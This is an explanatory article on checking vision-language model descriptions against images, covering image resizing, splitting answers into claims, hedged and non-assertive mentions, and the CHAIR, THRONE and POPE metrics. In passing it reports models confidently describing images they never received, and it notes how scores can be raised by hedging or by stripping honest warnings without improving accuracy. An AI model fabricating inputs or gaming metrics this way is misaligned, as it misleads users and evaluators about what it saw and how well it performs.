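# Checking what a vision-language model says against the image it was shown

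## What is being checked, and against what

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts, satellite pictures or medical scans. The text is fluent even when it is wrong. Sometimes the model reports an object that is not in the image or misreads the words on a sign. Such an error is usually called a *hallucination*. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competition to detect these errors, defines hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support.

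An evaluator can check a model's description of a photograph by looking at the photograph. To check most other things a language model writes, such as a claim about Portuguese history, someone first has to find a trustworthy source. Comparing a description with a photograph is still harder than it sounds, and one small example shows most of the difficulties.

### An invented example

The photograph and the answer in this example are both inventions. The photograph shows two people at a bus stop, a red bus, an empty bench, a shelter poster of a dog, a shop sign reading BAKERY, and a bicycle barely visible behind glass. Somebody has labelled it for a dataset, and the object labels list only person, bus and bench. A user asks a model to describe the picture, and the model writes:

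> Three people wait at a bus stop beside a red bus. The bench is empty, and a poster on the shelter shows a dog. A shop sign reads BAKERY. There may be a bicycle behind the glass. It is early morning and they are late for work.

Most of this is right, but the number of people is wrong. It is hard to say what in a photograph could make the last sentence right or wrong.

### How an image reaches the model

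A language model works on tokens, which are small pieces of text converted into vectors (lists of numbers). An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of how much energy these models use, describes the steps. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each one. A smaller network, the projector, then converts those vectors into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens together with the words of the question.

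In the Gemma 3 models that *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines, the encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model gets 256 visual tokens for the whole image. Each token represents a square about 56 pixels wide, though the match is only approximate because the encoder also mixes information between patches. A square of that size could hold several words of small print.

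Before any of this, software often resizes the image, and models differ a lot in how they do it. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* notes that resizing to a fixed size like this loses the extra detail in a larger original. Other models take images at or near their native size and produce more tokens for larger ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of this type, which merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token to reduce the token count. Another approach is to split a large image into tiles of, say, 448 × 448 pixels and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder.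 If a tile boundary runs through the red bus, the encoder processes each half separately, and the language model has to combine them.

The big commercial services publish their own rules for image size. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for its Claude models, defines a visual token as a block of 28 × 28 pixels, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens (the brackets mean rounding up). Each model has a limit, and a photograph of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 × 1449 on the newer models and to 1456 × 819 on the rest. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the "high" level reduces a 2048 × 2048 image to 1600 × 1600, while the "low" level makes it fit within 512 × 512. Astra keeps all but enormous images at full size by default, so shrinking is nearly no longer a problem for some users of the newest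 models. But the same file can still reach the same model at very different sizes, depending on a setting that the evaluator may not know about.

Suppose the bus-stop photograph is 3840 × 2160 pixels and the bicycle spans 100 pixels. After Anthropic's stronger reduction, it spans about 38, which is less than a patch and a half. An evaluator who zooms in on the original might make out spokes that are blurred in the image the model received. A verdict that ignores this difference can fault the model for missing detail that wasn't in its input.

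The file may also contain metadata, the information that a camera or program stores alongside the picture. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not receive it. If the camera recorded the time, an evaluator could use that metadata to check whether the picture really was taken in the early morning, but the model could not.

An evaluator can usually get the image that the model processed. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact resizing rule as code, so the evaluator can shrink the picture first, send the smaller version and keep it for the check. A setting also makes the service reject an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it without notice. Running the code is safer than estimating by eye. For example, a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels has both sides under the 1,568-pixel limit of the older models, but it is still shrunk to 924 × 1307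 because it needs 2,145 tokens and the budget is 1,568.

A model may fail to use details in an image even when the pixels are unchanged. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) placed images on a larger white canvas, leaving the picture itself untouched, and tested several model families on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. Accuracy fell by up to 10 per cent when the canvas grew in both directions. It fell by 5 to 18 per cent when the canvas grew in only one, even though that produced fewer tokens. They attribute the larger drop to the canvas's unusual shape, which disrupts how models encode the position of each patch. They tested only open models, none of them among the strongest now available, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a detail can survive resizing and be lost at a later stage of processing.

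### Two questions that look like one

All of this pulls apart two questions that are easy to run together.

- Is the claim true of the image?
- Did the model get the claim from the image?

Whether a claim is true depends only on the claim and the image. Where the claim came from is a fact about the model, and examining the image can't reveal it. For example, many buses are red, so a model could guess that the bus in the image is red and be right. A claim can also come from the image and be false, as when a model writes "three people" because it mistook a reflection in the glass for a person.

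Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) measure the gap most clearly in *Composition, Not Conversation*. They took 93 scenes that could be separated into layers, one for the background and one for each object, and wrote 300 questions about them. For each question, annotators recorded which layers supported the answer. In one condition, a model received the whole image and all the layers, and had to answer the question and name the layers that supported its answer. On average, eleven open models answered 58.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but got both the answer and the layers right on only 9.0 per cent. The two commercial models did better but still showed a wide gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 88.3 per cent correctly, and got both the answer and the layers right on 47.4 per cent.

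These joint figures are strict because the model's list of layers has to match the annotators' list. Sai Teja and colleagues also accept that a model may not have relied on the layers it names. It could use the right part of the picture and then report it incorrectly.

Another of their results avoids this objection. They gave the model the layers one at a time, so they knew exactly when the necessary evidence arrived, and many correct answers came before it. The share is 39.3 per cent in the paper's results but "nearly three in ten" in its conclusion, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On either figure, a large share of the answers that an ordinary accuracy score counts as correct cannot have come from the evidence meant to justify them.

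If an answer is right, whether the model used the image probably doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know what is in one photograph. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next photograph, since a model that guesses that buses are red will be wrong about a green one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of what happens inside models when they answer without relying on the image, states formally that a model's output alone cannot show whether it relied on the image. The study therefore compares the model's response with the image to its response without it. Testing whether an answer is true and testing whether it depends on the image are thus separate tasks.

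### Claims, references and verdicts

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that the model puts forward as true and that an evaluator can judge separately, such as "The bench is empty." A *mention* is only the appearance of a word for an object, whether or not the answer asserts that the object is there. "There is no dog on the pavement" mentions a dog and claims the opposite. Software that matches words against lists of objects can therefore flag an object that the answer doesn't claim is there. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to remove the word "orange" from their main results because the matching software kept flagging it as an object when the captions often meant the colour.

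The *reference* is whatever the evaluator compares a claim with, such as a set of object labels, a human's description, or the image itself. The choice of reference can change the result. For example, the labels for the bus-stop photograph don't include a poster, so checking against them gives no support for the claim about the poster, even though the poster is visible in the photograph.

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) argues that software cannot reliably detect hallucinations from the image alone, and that the tools that could help it, such as object detectors and text readers, make errors of their own. Its system therefore also uses a long description, written by a person, that covers nearly everything in the picture. This is a good argument about automatic checkers, but a weaker one about a careful person looking at the photograph. It also depends on having a description that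 thorough, since a one-line caption would probably leave out details such as the bakery.

The *verifier* is the person, model or tool that gives the verdict. A verifier that is itself a vision-language model is a *model judge*, and everything about resizing and patches applies to it too.

Each claim gets one of three verdicts. It is *supported* if the reference shows it to be true, as the photograph does for the red bus. It is *contradicted* if the reference shows it to be false, as with the claim that there are three people. It is *undecidable* if the image does not settle it, as with "they are late for work", since nothing in the picture indicates when anyone's shift begins. An object's absence can also contradict a claim. If the model had written that a cyclist was riding past in front of the bus, the photograph would contradict it, because a cyclist there would be visible.

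From here on, *hallucination* means a claim about the image that the image contradicts, or for which the image shows no evidence even though the thing claimed would be visible if it were there. Vázquez and colleagues use a broader definition that covers anything the image does not support, which would include the claim about being late for work. Their definition has some merit, because the model stated the lateness as a fact without grounds. But miscounting people who are in plain view and speculating about their day are different faults with different remedies, and an evaluator who gives them separate verdicts can still add them together later.

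### Kinds of error

Here is each kind of error, with an example from the bus stop.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | "A cyclist is riding past the bus", when there is none |
| Attribute | "A blue bus" |
| Count | "Three people", when there are two |
| Spatial or other relation | "The dog poster is on the side of the bus" |
| Misread text | "A shop sign reads BREWERY" |
| Wrong identity or background fact | The model gives one of the two people the name of an actor who is somebody else |
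| Omission | The user asks for everything in the picture, and the answer leaves out the bench |
| Description of an image that was never supplied | The upload fails, and the model describes a bus stop anyway |

Wada and colleagues sorted the errors in detailed captions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and found that 34.7 per cent involved attributes and 30.1 per cent objects. Misread text made up 12.3 per cent, numbers 10.0, relations 8.2 and wrong facts about named people or places 4.6. These proportions may differ for newer models, although Anthropic and OpenAI both still warn developers that their models may count only approximately and have trouble with precise positions.

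Comparing such percentages between papers is risky because researchers define the error types differently. If a model calls a cat a dog, Wada and colleagues count an object error, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attribute error, on the view that the animal is there and only its category is wrong. Position errors are similarly hard to compare. In *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating errors word by word, placing a door on the wrong side of the image is an attribute error, but wrongly placing a mirror above a sink is a relationship error because it involves two objects.

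None of these schemes covers omissions, because annotators mark the words that are wrong and cannot mark words the model did not write. A safe four-word answer could pass such a check with no errors.

The last row of the table covers what Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call a "mirage", a confident description of an image that the model never received. They found this behaviour in every frontier model they tested, and they distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. In a mirage the model makes up the input itself, so there is no image to compare the answer with, and we already know that the claims did not come from one.

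### The order of the work

The evaluator first extracts the claims from the answer, since one sentence can be half right. The evaluator must then choose the reference before any claim is judged, because that choice can decide the verdict, as the dog poster shows. The verifier then judges each claim. Next, the evaluator tests whether the answer depended on the image by withholding or altering it and asking again. Finally, before scoring, the evaluator sets aside claims that the image cannot settle, so that they don't accidentally count for or against the model.

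## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The bus-stop answer begins "Three people wait at a bus stop beside a red bus." An evaluator who judges that sentence as a whole marks it wrong, and the model gets no credit for the bus stop, the bus or its colour. If the evaluator first splits the sentence into claims, one is wrong and most of the others are right. The score depends partly on how the evaluator splits the sentence, and researchers do this differently.

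Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested how much the splitting method matters for text without images. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of twelve language models and computed FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. Changing only the splitting method changed the scores. The average number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentences also varied by method, from 20.0 to 42.3.

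A model might call Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", and the sentence can be split into claims badly in several ways. If the list of claims leaves out "food critic", the check misses an error. If it adds that he was a dancer, the check counts an error the model didn't make. If it keeps "French mathematician" as one claim, the result doesn't show which half is false.

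### From sentences to claims

The first step is to separate description from interpretation. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer at its punctuation marks and uses ChatGPT to label each piece as descriptive or analytical. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", the first piece is descriptive and the second analytical. Only descriptive pieces go on to the next step. ChatGPT's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 90.7 per cent of 1,382 pieces. With an average of 7.68 pieces per answer, this means about seven mislabelled pieces in every ten answers. A newer model would probably do better, but the distinction itself is unclear. The paper treats students who "are focused on their tasks" as description in one example, but a boy's "focus and determination" as analysis in another.

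Analytical pieces made up nearly half of the answers that Jing and colleagues annotated, and most of the answers to complex questions. Leaving these pieces out raises the score of a model that speculates a lot, because a verifier limited to yes or no would reject much of the speculation, but including them makes some verdicts close to arbitrary. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), which presents a method for removing doubtful claims from answers, gives two examples from an existing dataset. The "camaraderie and teamwork" of some baseball players counts as false, while the "cozy and inviting atmosphere" around a pizza counts as true.

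But dropping whole analytical pieces also lets errors through. One such piece in the FaithScore paper cites "the presence of the ramp and the sidewalk" as evidence that a boy is practising on his skateboard. If there had been no ramp, and no earlier sentence had mentioned one, the evaluation would have missed the error. An evaluator can check the claim that there is a ramp and set aside only the inference.

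Next, the evaluator splits the descriptive sentences into single facts. Jing and colleagues sort facts into five types: entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. From "The image features a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it", they get five facts:

- There is a couch.
- There is a cat.
- A cat is lying on a couch.
- There is a red couch.
- There is a velvet couch.

The annotated answers contained 11.3 facts on average. CHAIR, an older metric that detects only object words, found 2.4 objects per answer. A check limited to objects therefore misses most of what a model writes about a picture.

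Each claim also has to make sense when a verifier reads it alone, so the evaluator replaces pronouns. "They are late for work" becomes "The people at the bus stop are late for work." It shouldn't become "The three people are late for work", because if the count is wrong, the error would make a second claim false. Vague nouns can hide an error. If an answer describes a man in a hat holding a dog, the claims "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is holding a dog" would both be true of a photograph in which one man has the hat and a different man has the dog. The second claim should be "The man in the hat is holding a dog", which is false of that photograph.

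Splitting an answer into claims must preserve its negations and hedges. "There are no cars" is itself a claim, and a photograph with a car in it contradicts it. If the split drops "no", the evaluator checks the opposite of what the model wrote.

Splitting an answer can also produce duplicate claims. From "The two suitcases in the image are black", ChatGPT produced the claim "There are two suitcases" twice. A duplicate raises the score if the claim is true and lowers it if the claim is false, even though the vision-language model made the claim only once.

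The evaluator then sorts the claims by the evidence needed to check them. The evaluator can check a count of people by looking at the image. Reading a shop sign requires enough resolution, identifying a person by name requires outside knowledge, and determining the time of day may require the camera's timestamp. A claim about someone's motives may be impossible to settle with the available evidence.

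Researchers disagree about what to do with claims that the image can't settle. The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of human-written hallucinations, generally treats them as hallucinations, such as "This is a beach in Thailand" written about an image of a generic tropical beach. A checking prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of training models to write better captions, does not count them as hallucinations. If the claim list records what could settle each claim, the evaluator can apply either rule later.

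Comparing the finished list with the answer is a useful last step. In a sample of 100 answers, Jing and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented only 2 per cent of the extracted facts. Omissions may be the bigger worry, because they can't be seen from the list alone. The pizza description that Atabuzzaman and colleagues show also mentions a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle, but none of these appears among its six claims, so the vision-language model could have made them all up without affecting its score.

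*ClaimDiff-RL* uses a prompt to compare the model's caption with a reference caption, list the differences, and check only those against the image. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any mistake that appears in both captions.

### Many small claims or a few large ones

Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, split text much less than Jing and colleagues do. Their task is to decide whether an image supports a short statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. They instruct a language model to use the fewest claims that cover the statement, to keep the parts of one event together, and not to add a general claim that a more specific one already covers. Under these rules, 63.6 per cent of the test statements stayed whole and 31.8 per cent split in two. One of the researchers checked 100 splits by hand and found that 98 added nothing to the statement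 and 96 left nothing out.

Under these rules, the sentence about the cat would probably stay in one piece. If the couch is really blue, the whole sentence then counts as wrong, whereas splitting it into five small facts leaves four of them right. If there is no couch and the cat is lying on a rug, four of the five small facts are wrong, although most people would say the model made one mistake. Fine splitting therefore penalizes a wrong object more than a wrong detail. An evaluator can reduce the penalty for a wrong object by judging the couch's colour and material only if there is a couch.

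Fine splitting also produces many easy claims, which can make a mediocre description look good. A model that writes "a red bus" gets credit for the bus and again for its colour. Wanner and colleagues still favour the method that yields the most claims that follow from the text, because small claims show exactly where a text departs from its source, which is a real advantage. Their own method draws on Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, so each claim gives a property of one thing or a relation between two.

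Very small claims can also lose information that the verifier needs. Vethiappan and colleagues judged each fact separately and then combined the verdicts with a fixed rule, under which one contradicted fact makes the whole statement contradicted. Compared with judging the statement whole, this corrected 468 errors and introduced 644 new ones in 17,901 test cases. When they showed the model all the facts together, as parts of one statement, accuracy was slightly higher than without splitting (75.7 against 75.4 per cent). The combining rule caused some of the new errors, because one wrong verdict can make the result for the whole statement wrong. Scoring claims one by one avoids this problem but can still lose context. A simple remedy is to give the verifier the full answer along with each claim.

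Splitting a long description into small claims still seems better, because the score then shows where the errors are. An evaluator should never compare two models after splitting their answers by different rules.

### What to do with "maybe"

The bus-stop answer includes the sentence "There may be a bicycle behind the glass." Published methods disagree about what to do with it.

Jing and colleagues would probably drop a hedged claim. They have no explicit rule about hedges, but their examples label "which is likely a swan" and "They appear to be onlookers" as analytical, so neither is checked. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead use a prompt that removes the hedge and restates the claim as a direct assertion, such as "There is a bicycle behind the glass." Under the guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, annotators should not mark the uncertain phrase itself, such as "it seems" or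 "possibly", but they appear to be free to mark what follows it.

The photograph does contain a bicycle, so restating the claim adds one more supported claim to the list. If there were no bicycle, restating the claim would add an error. Dropping the claim adds nothing in either case.

Both rules have bad side effects. If hedged statements don't count, a model can raise its score by writing "possibly" in front of every object it is uncertain about, which makes its descriptions less useful. If hedges are treated as assertions, a model that correctly expressed doubt gets the same penalty as one that was confidently wrong. The second rule suits Atabuzzaman and colleagues, who want to filter out false claims and need each claim to be plainly true or false, but it is a poor way to test whether a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

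It is better to keep hedged statements on a separate list and record whether what each one mentions is in the image. The evaluator can then see how often hedged statements are right, and can still merge the lists if someone wants a single score.

### Mentions that are not claims

Much automatic checking skips claim extraction and treats every object word as a claim that the object is in the image. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, measured the errors this causes. They built NAME-Bench, a collection of 25,497 object mentions from captions that five open models wrote for photographs in COCO, a large image dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object.

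Hsu and colleagues recorded two facts about each mention. One is whether the caption asserts that the object is in the picture, which depends only on the wording. The other is whether the object is in the picture, which depends only on the image. A mention counts as a hallucination if the caption asserts an object that isn't there. They call a mention non-assertive if the caption names an object without asserting its presence, and they distinguish four types:

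- depictive, such as "a cake adorned with a picture of a dog"
- purpose, such as "a bench for people to sit on"
- negated, such as "no people are visible"
- hedged, such as "there may be a cat on the sofa"

It's easy to make this mistake even when extracting claims. One of the worked examples that Jing and colleagues give ChatGPT describes motorcyclists outside a "gathering spot for women", and one of the facts they extract from it is that there are women. Under NAME-Bench's rules, "for women" is a purpose mention, not a claim that any women are there.

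A non-assertive mention can still be part of a claim about something else. "A cake adorned with a picture of a dog" claims that there's a picture of a dog, though not an actual dog. And "no people are visible" is false if somebody is standing in the corner. NAME-Bench classes every negated mention as non-assertive, even when the object is there, so it never counts false denials as hallucinations. An evaluator who works from a list of claims should count them.

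GPT-4o sorted the mentions by reading the captions without the images. To check its work, two people labelled 250 mentions. Their agreement on usage, meaning whether a mention was a correct assertion, a hallucination or non-assertive, gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's usage labels matched theirs 90.9 per cent of the time. Agreement on the type of mention ranged from 82.6 per cent for hedges to 98.9 per cent for negations. Hsu and colleagues excluded phrases such as "teddy bear" and "hot dog", in which the matched word doesn't refer to the object. They also dropped "orange" entirely because of confusion with the colour, a problem Chen and colleagues also had.

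To see how common these mentions are in ordinary captions, they had each model describe 2,000 random images.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of object mentions that are non-assertive | 1.3% | 4.2–5.0% |
| Share of asserted objects that are absent | 28.2% | 5.7–8.9% |

If a metric counts mentions as claims, LLaVA-1.5's score barely changes, because the model's real errors far outnumber the false alarms. The newer models make far fewer real errors and use more non-assertive language, so the same mistake distorts their scores a lot.

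Hsu and colleagues tested two standard metrics. CHAIR compares the object words in a caption with the objects that people have labelled in the image. THRONE uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that each object is present. CHAIR counted 46 to 54 per cent of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the captioning model, and THRONE counted 48 to 55 per cent. CHAIR mostly avoids counting the rest because the object is in the picture anyway. THRONE handles negation much better, counting at most 14 per cent of negated mentions as hallucinations, compared with 30 to 68 per cent for CHAIR. But it does worse on depictions, and neither metric handles hedges well.

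In every 1,000 object mentions in captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newer models, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts about 25 of those as hallucinations. Of the other 950, about 63 assert something that isn't there, and CHAIR catches about 43. It misses some because it also counts any object mentioned in a human-written caption as present. So CHAIR reports about 68 hallucinations, more than a third of which aren't hallucinations. Across the four newer models, Hsu and colleagues put that share at 28 to 37 per cent, against about 2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

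A developer could therefore improve a model's score without making it more accurate. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped writing phrases like "possibly a bird" and "no cars are visible", CHAIR's count would fall from about 68 to about 43, but the model would still make the same 63 real errors and users would lose some honest warnings.

Hallucination detectors, which flag suspicious words mostly by using signals from inside the captioning model, have the same weakness. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve, each set to flag 10 per cent of correct assertions, and found that they flagged between 14 and 80 per cent of non-assertive mentions. One that measures the model's attention to the image flagged nearly every negation, presumably because the image contains nothing to attend to when the model writes "no cars".

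Detectors that learn from examples can improve if their training data includes non-assertive mentions. For LLaVA-1.5, about 100 such examples were enough to cut false alarms to 4 to 6 per cent. The newer models needed five to ten times as many, and the detectors then missed more real errors. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one detector caught 51 per cent of real errors, down from 64 per cent.

A more obvious fix is to remove non-assertive mentions before checking. Hsu and colleagues built a filter that reads the caption without the image and discards the mentions it classifies as non-assertive. It caught 62 to 69 per cent of non-assertive mentions, but it also discarded 0.2 per cent of real hallucinations for LLaVA-1.5 and 2 to 4 per cent for the newer models. The newer models probably lost more because they use similar wording when they hedge about an object and when they assert one that isn't there.

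Losing 2 to 4 per cent of the real errors is a small loss if a third of the reported errors are false. But the lost errors are the ones that sound most like hedges, so a model that often makes that kind of error would look better than it is. The filter is a small classifier whose training data included at most 108 non-assertive examples. Having a capable language model read every mention, as GPT-4o did for the dataset, would probably work better, but it costs more.

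These numbers should be read with caution because the five models are all small, the captions are short, and COCO's labels miss some objects, so a few of the "hallucinations" must be real things that nobody labelled. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that treating hedges as non-assertive is a choice, and they also retrained the detectors with hedges counted as claims. When the training data included no non-assertive examples, these detectors still flagged 29 to 58 per cent of the remaining non-assertive mentions on the newer models.

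### The bus-stop answer as a list

Here is the whole bus-stop answer after splitting. The bus in the photograph is standing next to the stop.

| | Claim | What could settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are people at a bus stop | Looking | Supported |
| 2 | There are three people | Counting | Contradicted |
| 3 | The people are waiting | Perhaps their posture | Undecidable |
| 4 | There is a bus | Looking | Supported |
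| 5 | The bus is red | Looking | Supported |
| 6 | The bus is beside the stop | Looking | Supported |
| 7 | There is a bench | Looking | Supported |
| 8 | The bench is empty | Looking | Supported |
| 9 | There is a poster on the shelter | Looking | Supported |
| 10 | The poster on the shelter shows a dog | Looking | Supported |
| 11 | A shop sign reads BAKERY | Reading | Supported |
| 12 | It is early morning | The camera's clock | Undecidable |
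| 13 | The people are late for work | Asking them | Undecidable |
| Hedged | There may be a bicycle behind the glass | Looking closely | Kept apart; the bicycle is there |

That makes 13 asserted claims and one hedged mention. Of the asserted claims, 9 are supported, 1 is contradicted and 3 are undecidable. The dog is a depictive mention, so the list includes a claim that the poster shows a dog, but no claim that a dog is at the bus stop.

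The answer could reasonably be split in other ways. Separating the existence of the people from their location, and the existence of the sign from its wording, would give 15 claims. Under the rules of Vethiappan and colleagues, the first sentence would probably stay whole, leaving about six claims, and the number of supported ones would drop from nine to three. The model's one counting error would then make the whole sentence count as unsupported, including the correct details about the bus and its colour.

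Small changes in wording can also change the list of claims. If the model had written only that people "wait for a bus", Hsu and colleagues would treat the bus as a purpose mention, because people can wait for a bus that hasn't come. The list would then not include claims 4 to 6.

Annotators are most likely to disagree about claim 3. Two people are standing at a bus stop, and most of us would say they're waiting. A stricter annotator would point out that they might have just got off the bus or stopped there to talk. Both readings are reasonable, and the more generous one changes the totals to 10 supported, 1 contradicted and 2 undecidable. The evaluator should decide how much ordinary inference to allow before the judging starts, and apply the same rule to every model. If annotators still disagree, it is better to record the disagreement than to report only the majority vote.

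## Checking against existing object labels

After listing the claims, the evaluator needs a reference to compare them with. The option that takes the least work is a list of objects that somebody has already labelled in the image, because a program can then check thousands of answers without anyone looking at the images. But the labels can leave out things that are in the image, like the dog poster at the bus stop.

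### Matching words to labels

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the best-known check of this kind, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

- CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

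The captions of 2018 were single sentences of about nine words, so CHAIRₛ gave the share of captions with at least one invented object.

The program splits each caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, so "player" counts as a person. A rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Words outside the list, such as "poster", do not affect the score.

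An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the COCO labels nor in the captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because each has gaps. COCO's only table label is for dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. People also leave many objects out of their captions. Using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and the increase was largely spurious.

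CHAIR was useful from the start because it caught errors that the standard scores of the time could miss. Between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of the captions that Rohrbach and colleagues tested contained a hallucinated object. One of the standard scores, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption resembles human ones. When the researchers trained a model to maximize CIDEr, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

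The bus-stop answer shows how CHAIR can go wrong. The answer mentions a person, bus, bench, dog and bicycle, all of which are COCO categories, but the labels list only the first three. Counting each category once, CHAIRᵢ is 2/5, or 40 per cent, and CHAIRₛ counts the whole answer as a failure. But the dog and the bicycle are not errors, since the dog is on a poster and the bicycle is behind the glass. The real error, "three people", passes because "person" is on the list. A model could delete the dog and the bicycle, keep the miscount, and get a perfect score. If a caption had mentioned the dog on the poster, CHAIRᵢ would drop to 20 per cent for the same answer.

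Researchers still use CHAIR, now on much longer texts. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), a study of how to reduce hallucinations, applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIRₛ treats the whole description as one unit, so a single invented object counts the same in a long description as in a short caption.

Length affects the scores in other ways too. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models either to "generate a short caption" or to "provide a brief description" of COCO images. For LLaVA, the second wording raised CHAIRᵢ from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent and CHAIRₛ from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent. LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ was lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first wording but slightly higher with the second. InstructBLIP did best with both, but its captions averaged only about eight words, so it had few chances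 to mention an object that wasn't there.

A model can also score well with captions that mention almost no objects. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that a model could name one object correctly, write "A natural scene" for every other picture, and get a perfect CHAIR score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) guards against this by also reporting recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions.

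### Reading the description instead of matching words

Kaul and colleagues built THRONE to fix CHAIR's word matching. CHAIR counts a "toilet seat" as a chair because "seat" is on its list of synonyms for "chair". It also counts a hallucinated person when a description says a fruit display would appeal to customers.

THRONE asks the vision-language model to describe each image in detail. Three small language models then read the description, without the image, and answer whether it implies that a given object is present. They do this for all 80 COCO categories, with three wordings of the question, which gives nine answers per category. If the nine don't all agree, THRONE leaves that category out of the score for that description. Otherwise it compares the answer with the COCO labels.

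THRONE's score combines precision (P), the share of asserted objects that the labels confirm, with recall (R), the share of labelled objects that the description asserts. The formula, F₀.₅ = 1.25PR ÷ (0.25P + R), gives precision more weight because invented objects lower precision.

Using human judgements on a sample, Kaul and colleagues estimated that about 96 per cent of the hallucinations THRONE reported were real, compared with 91 per cent for CHAIR. That cuts the share of false alarms by more than half. The advantage may be smaller for newer models, because they use more non-assertive mentions, which Hsu and colleagues found THRONE often miscounts. Reading the model's text more accurately also doesn't help when the image's object labels are wrong.

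### Asking yes or no

Another way to avoid interpreting captions is to ask the model directly whether an object is there, as Li and colleagues do in POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). They took 500 COCO images with several labelled objects each and wrote six questions per image, of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three are about labelled objects, so the expected answer is yes, and three are about objects that are not among the labels.

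POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- *Random* picks them by chance.
- *Popular* picks the objects that are most common in the dataset.
- *Adversarial* picks the objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image.

The second and third versions exploit a pattern in the models' errors. In captions from four models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO. InstructBLIP, the best of the models Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7 per cent of the random questions correctly, 81.4 per cent of the popular ones and 74.4 per cent of the adversarial ones.

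For the bus stop image, an adversarial question might well be about a bicycle, since bicycles often appear near people and buses. The bicycle behind the glass is missing from the label list, so a model that correctly reports it is marked wrong.

For POPE, precision (P) is the share of the model's yes answers that match a yes label, and recall (R) is the share of questions labelled yes that the model answers with yes. The main score is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). Li and colleagues also report the share of yes answers, which should be close to half.

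The other numbers can be misleading without that last one. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every popular question, which gave it an accuracy of 50 per cent and an F1 of 66.7. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same accuracy for Qwen2-VL on the random questions, 50.8 per cent, but an F1 of only 3.4. These figures imply that the model answered yes to only about 27 of 3,000 questions. The paper's correction method raised the accuracy to 81.3 per cent, but much of that gain may come from repairing a faulty set-up. In a different test of the same model, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that it answered yes for 85 per cent of images that did show the object.

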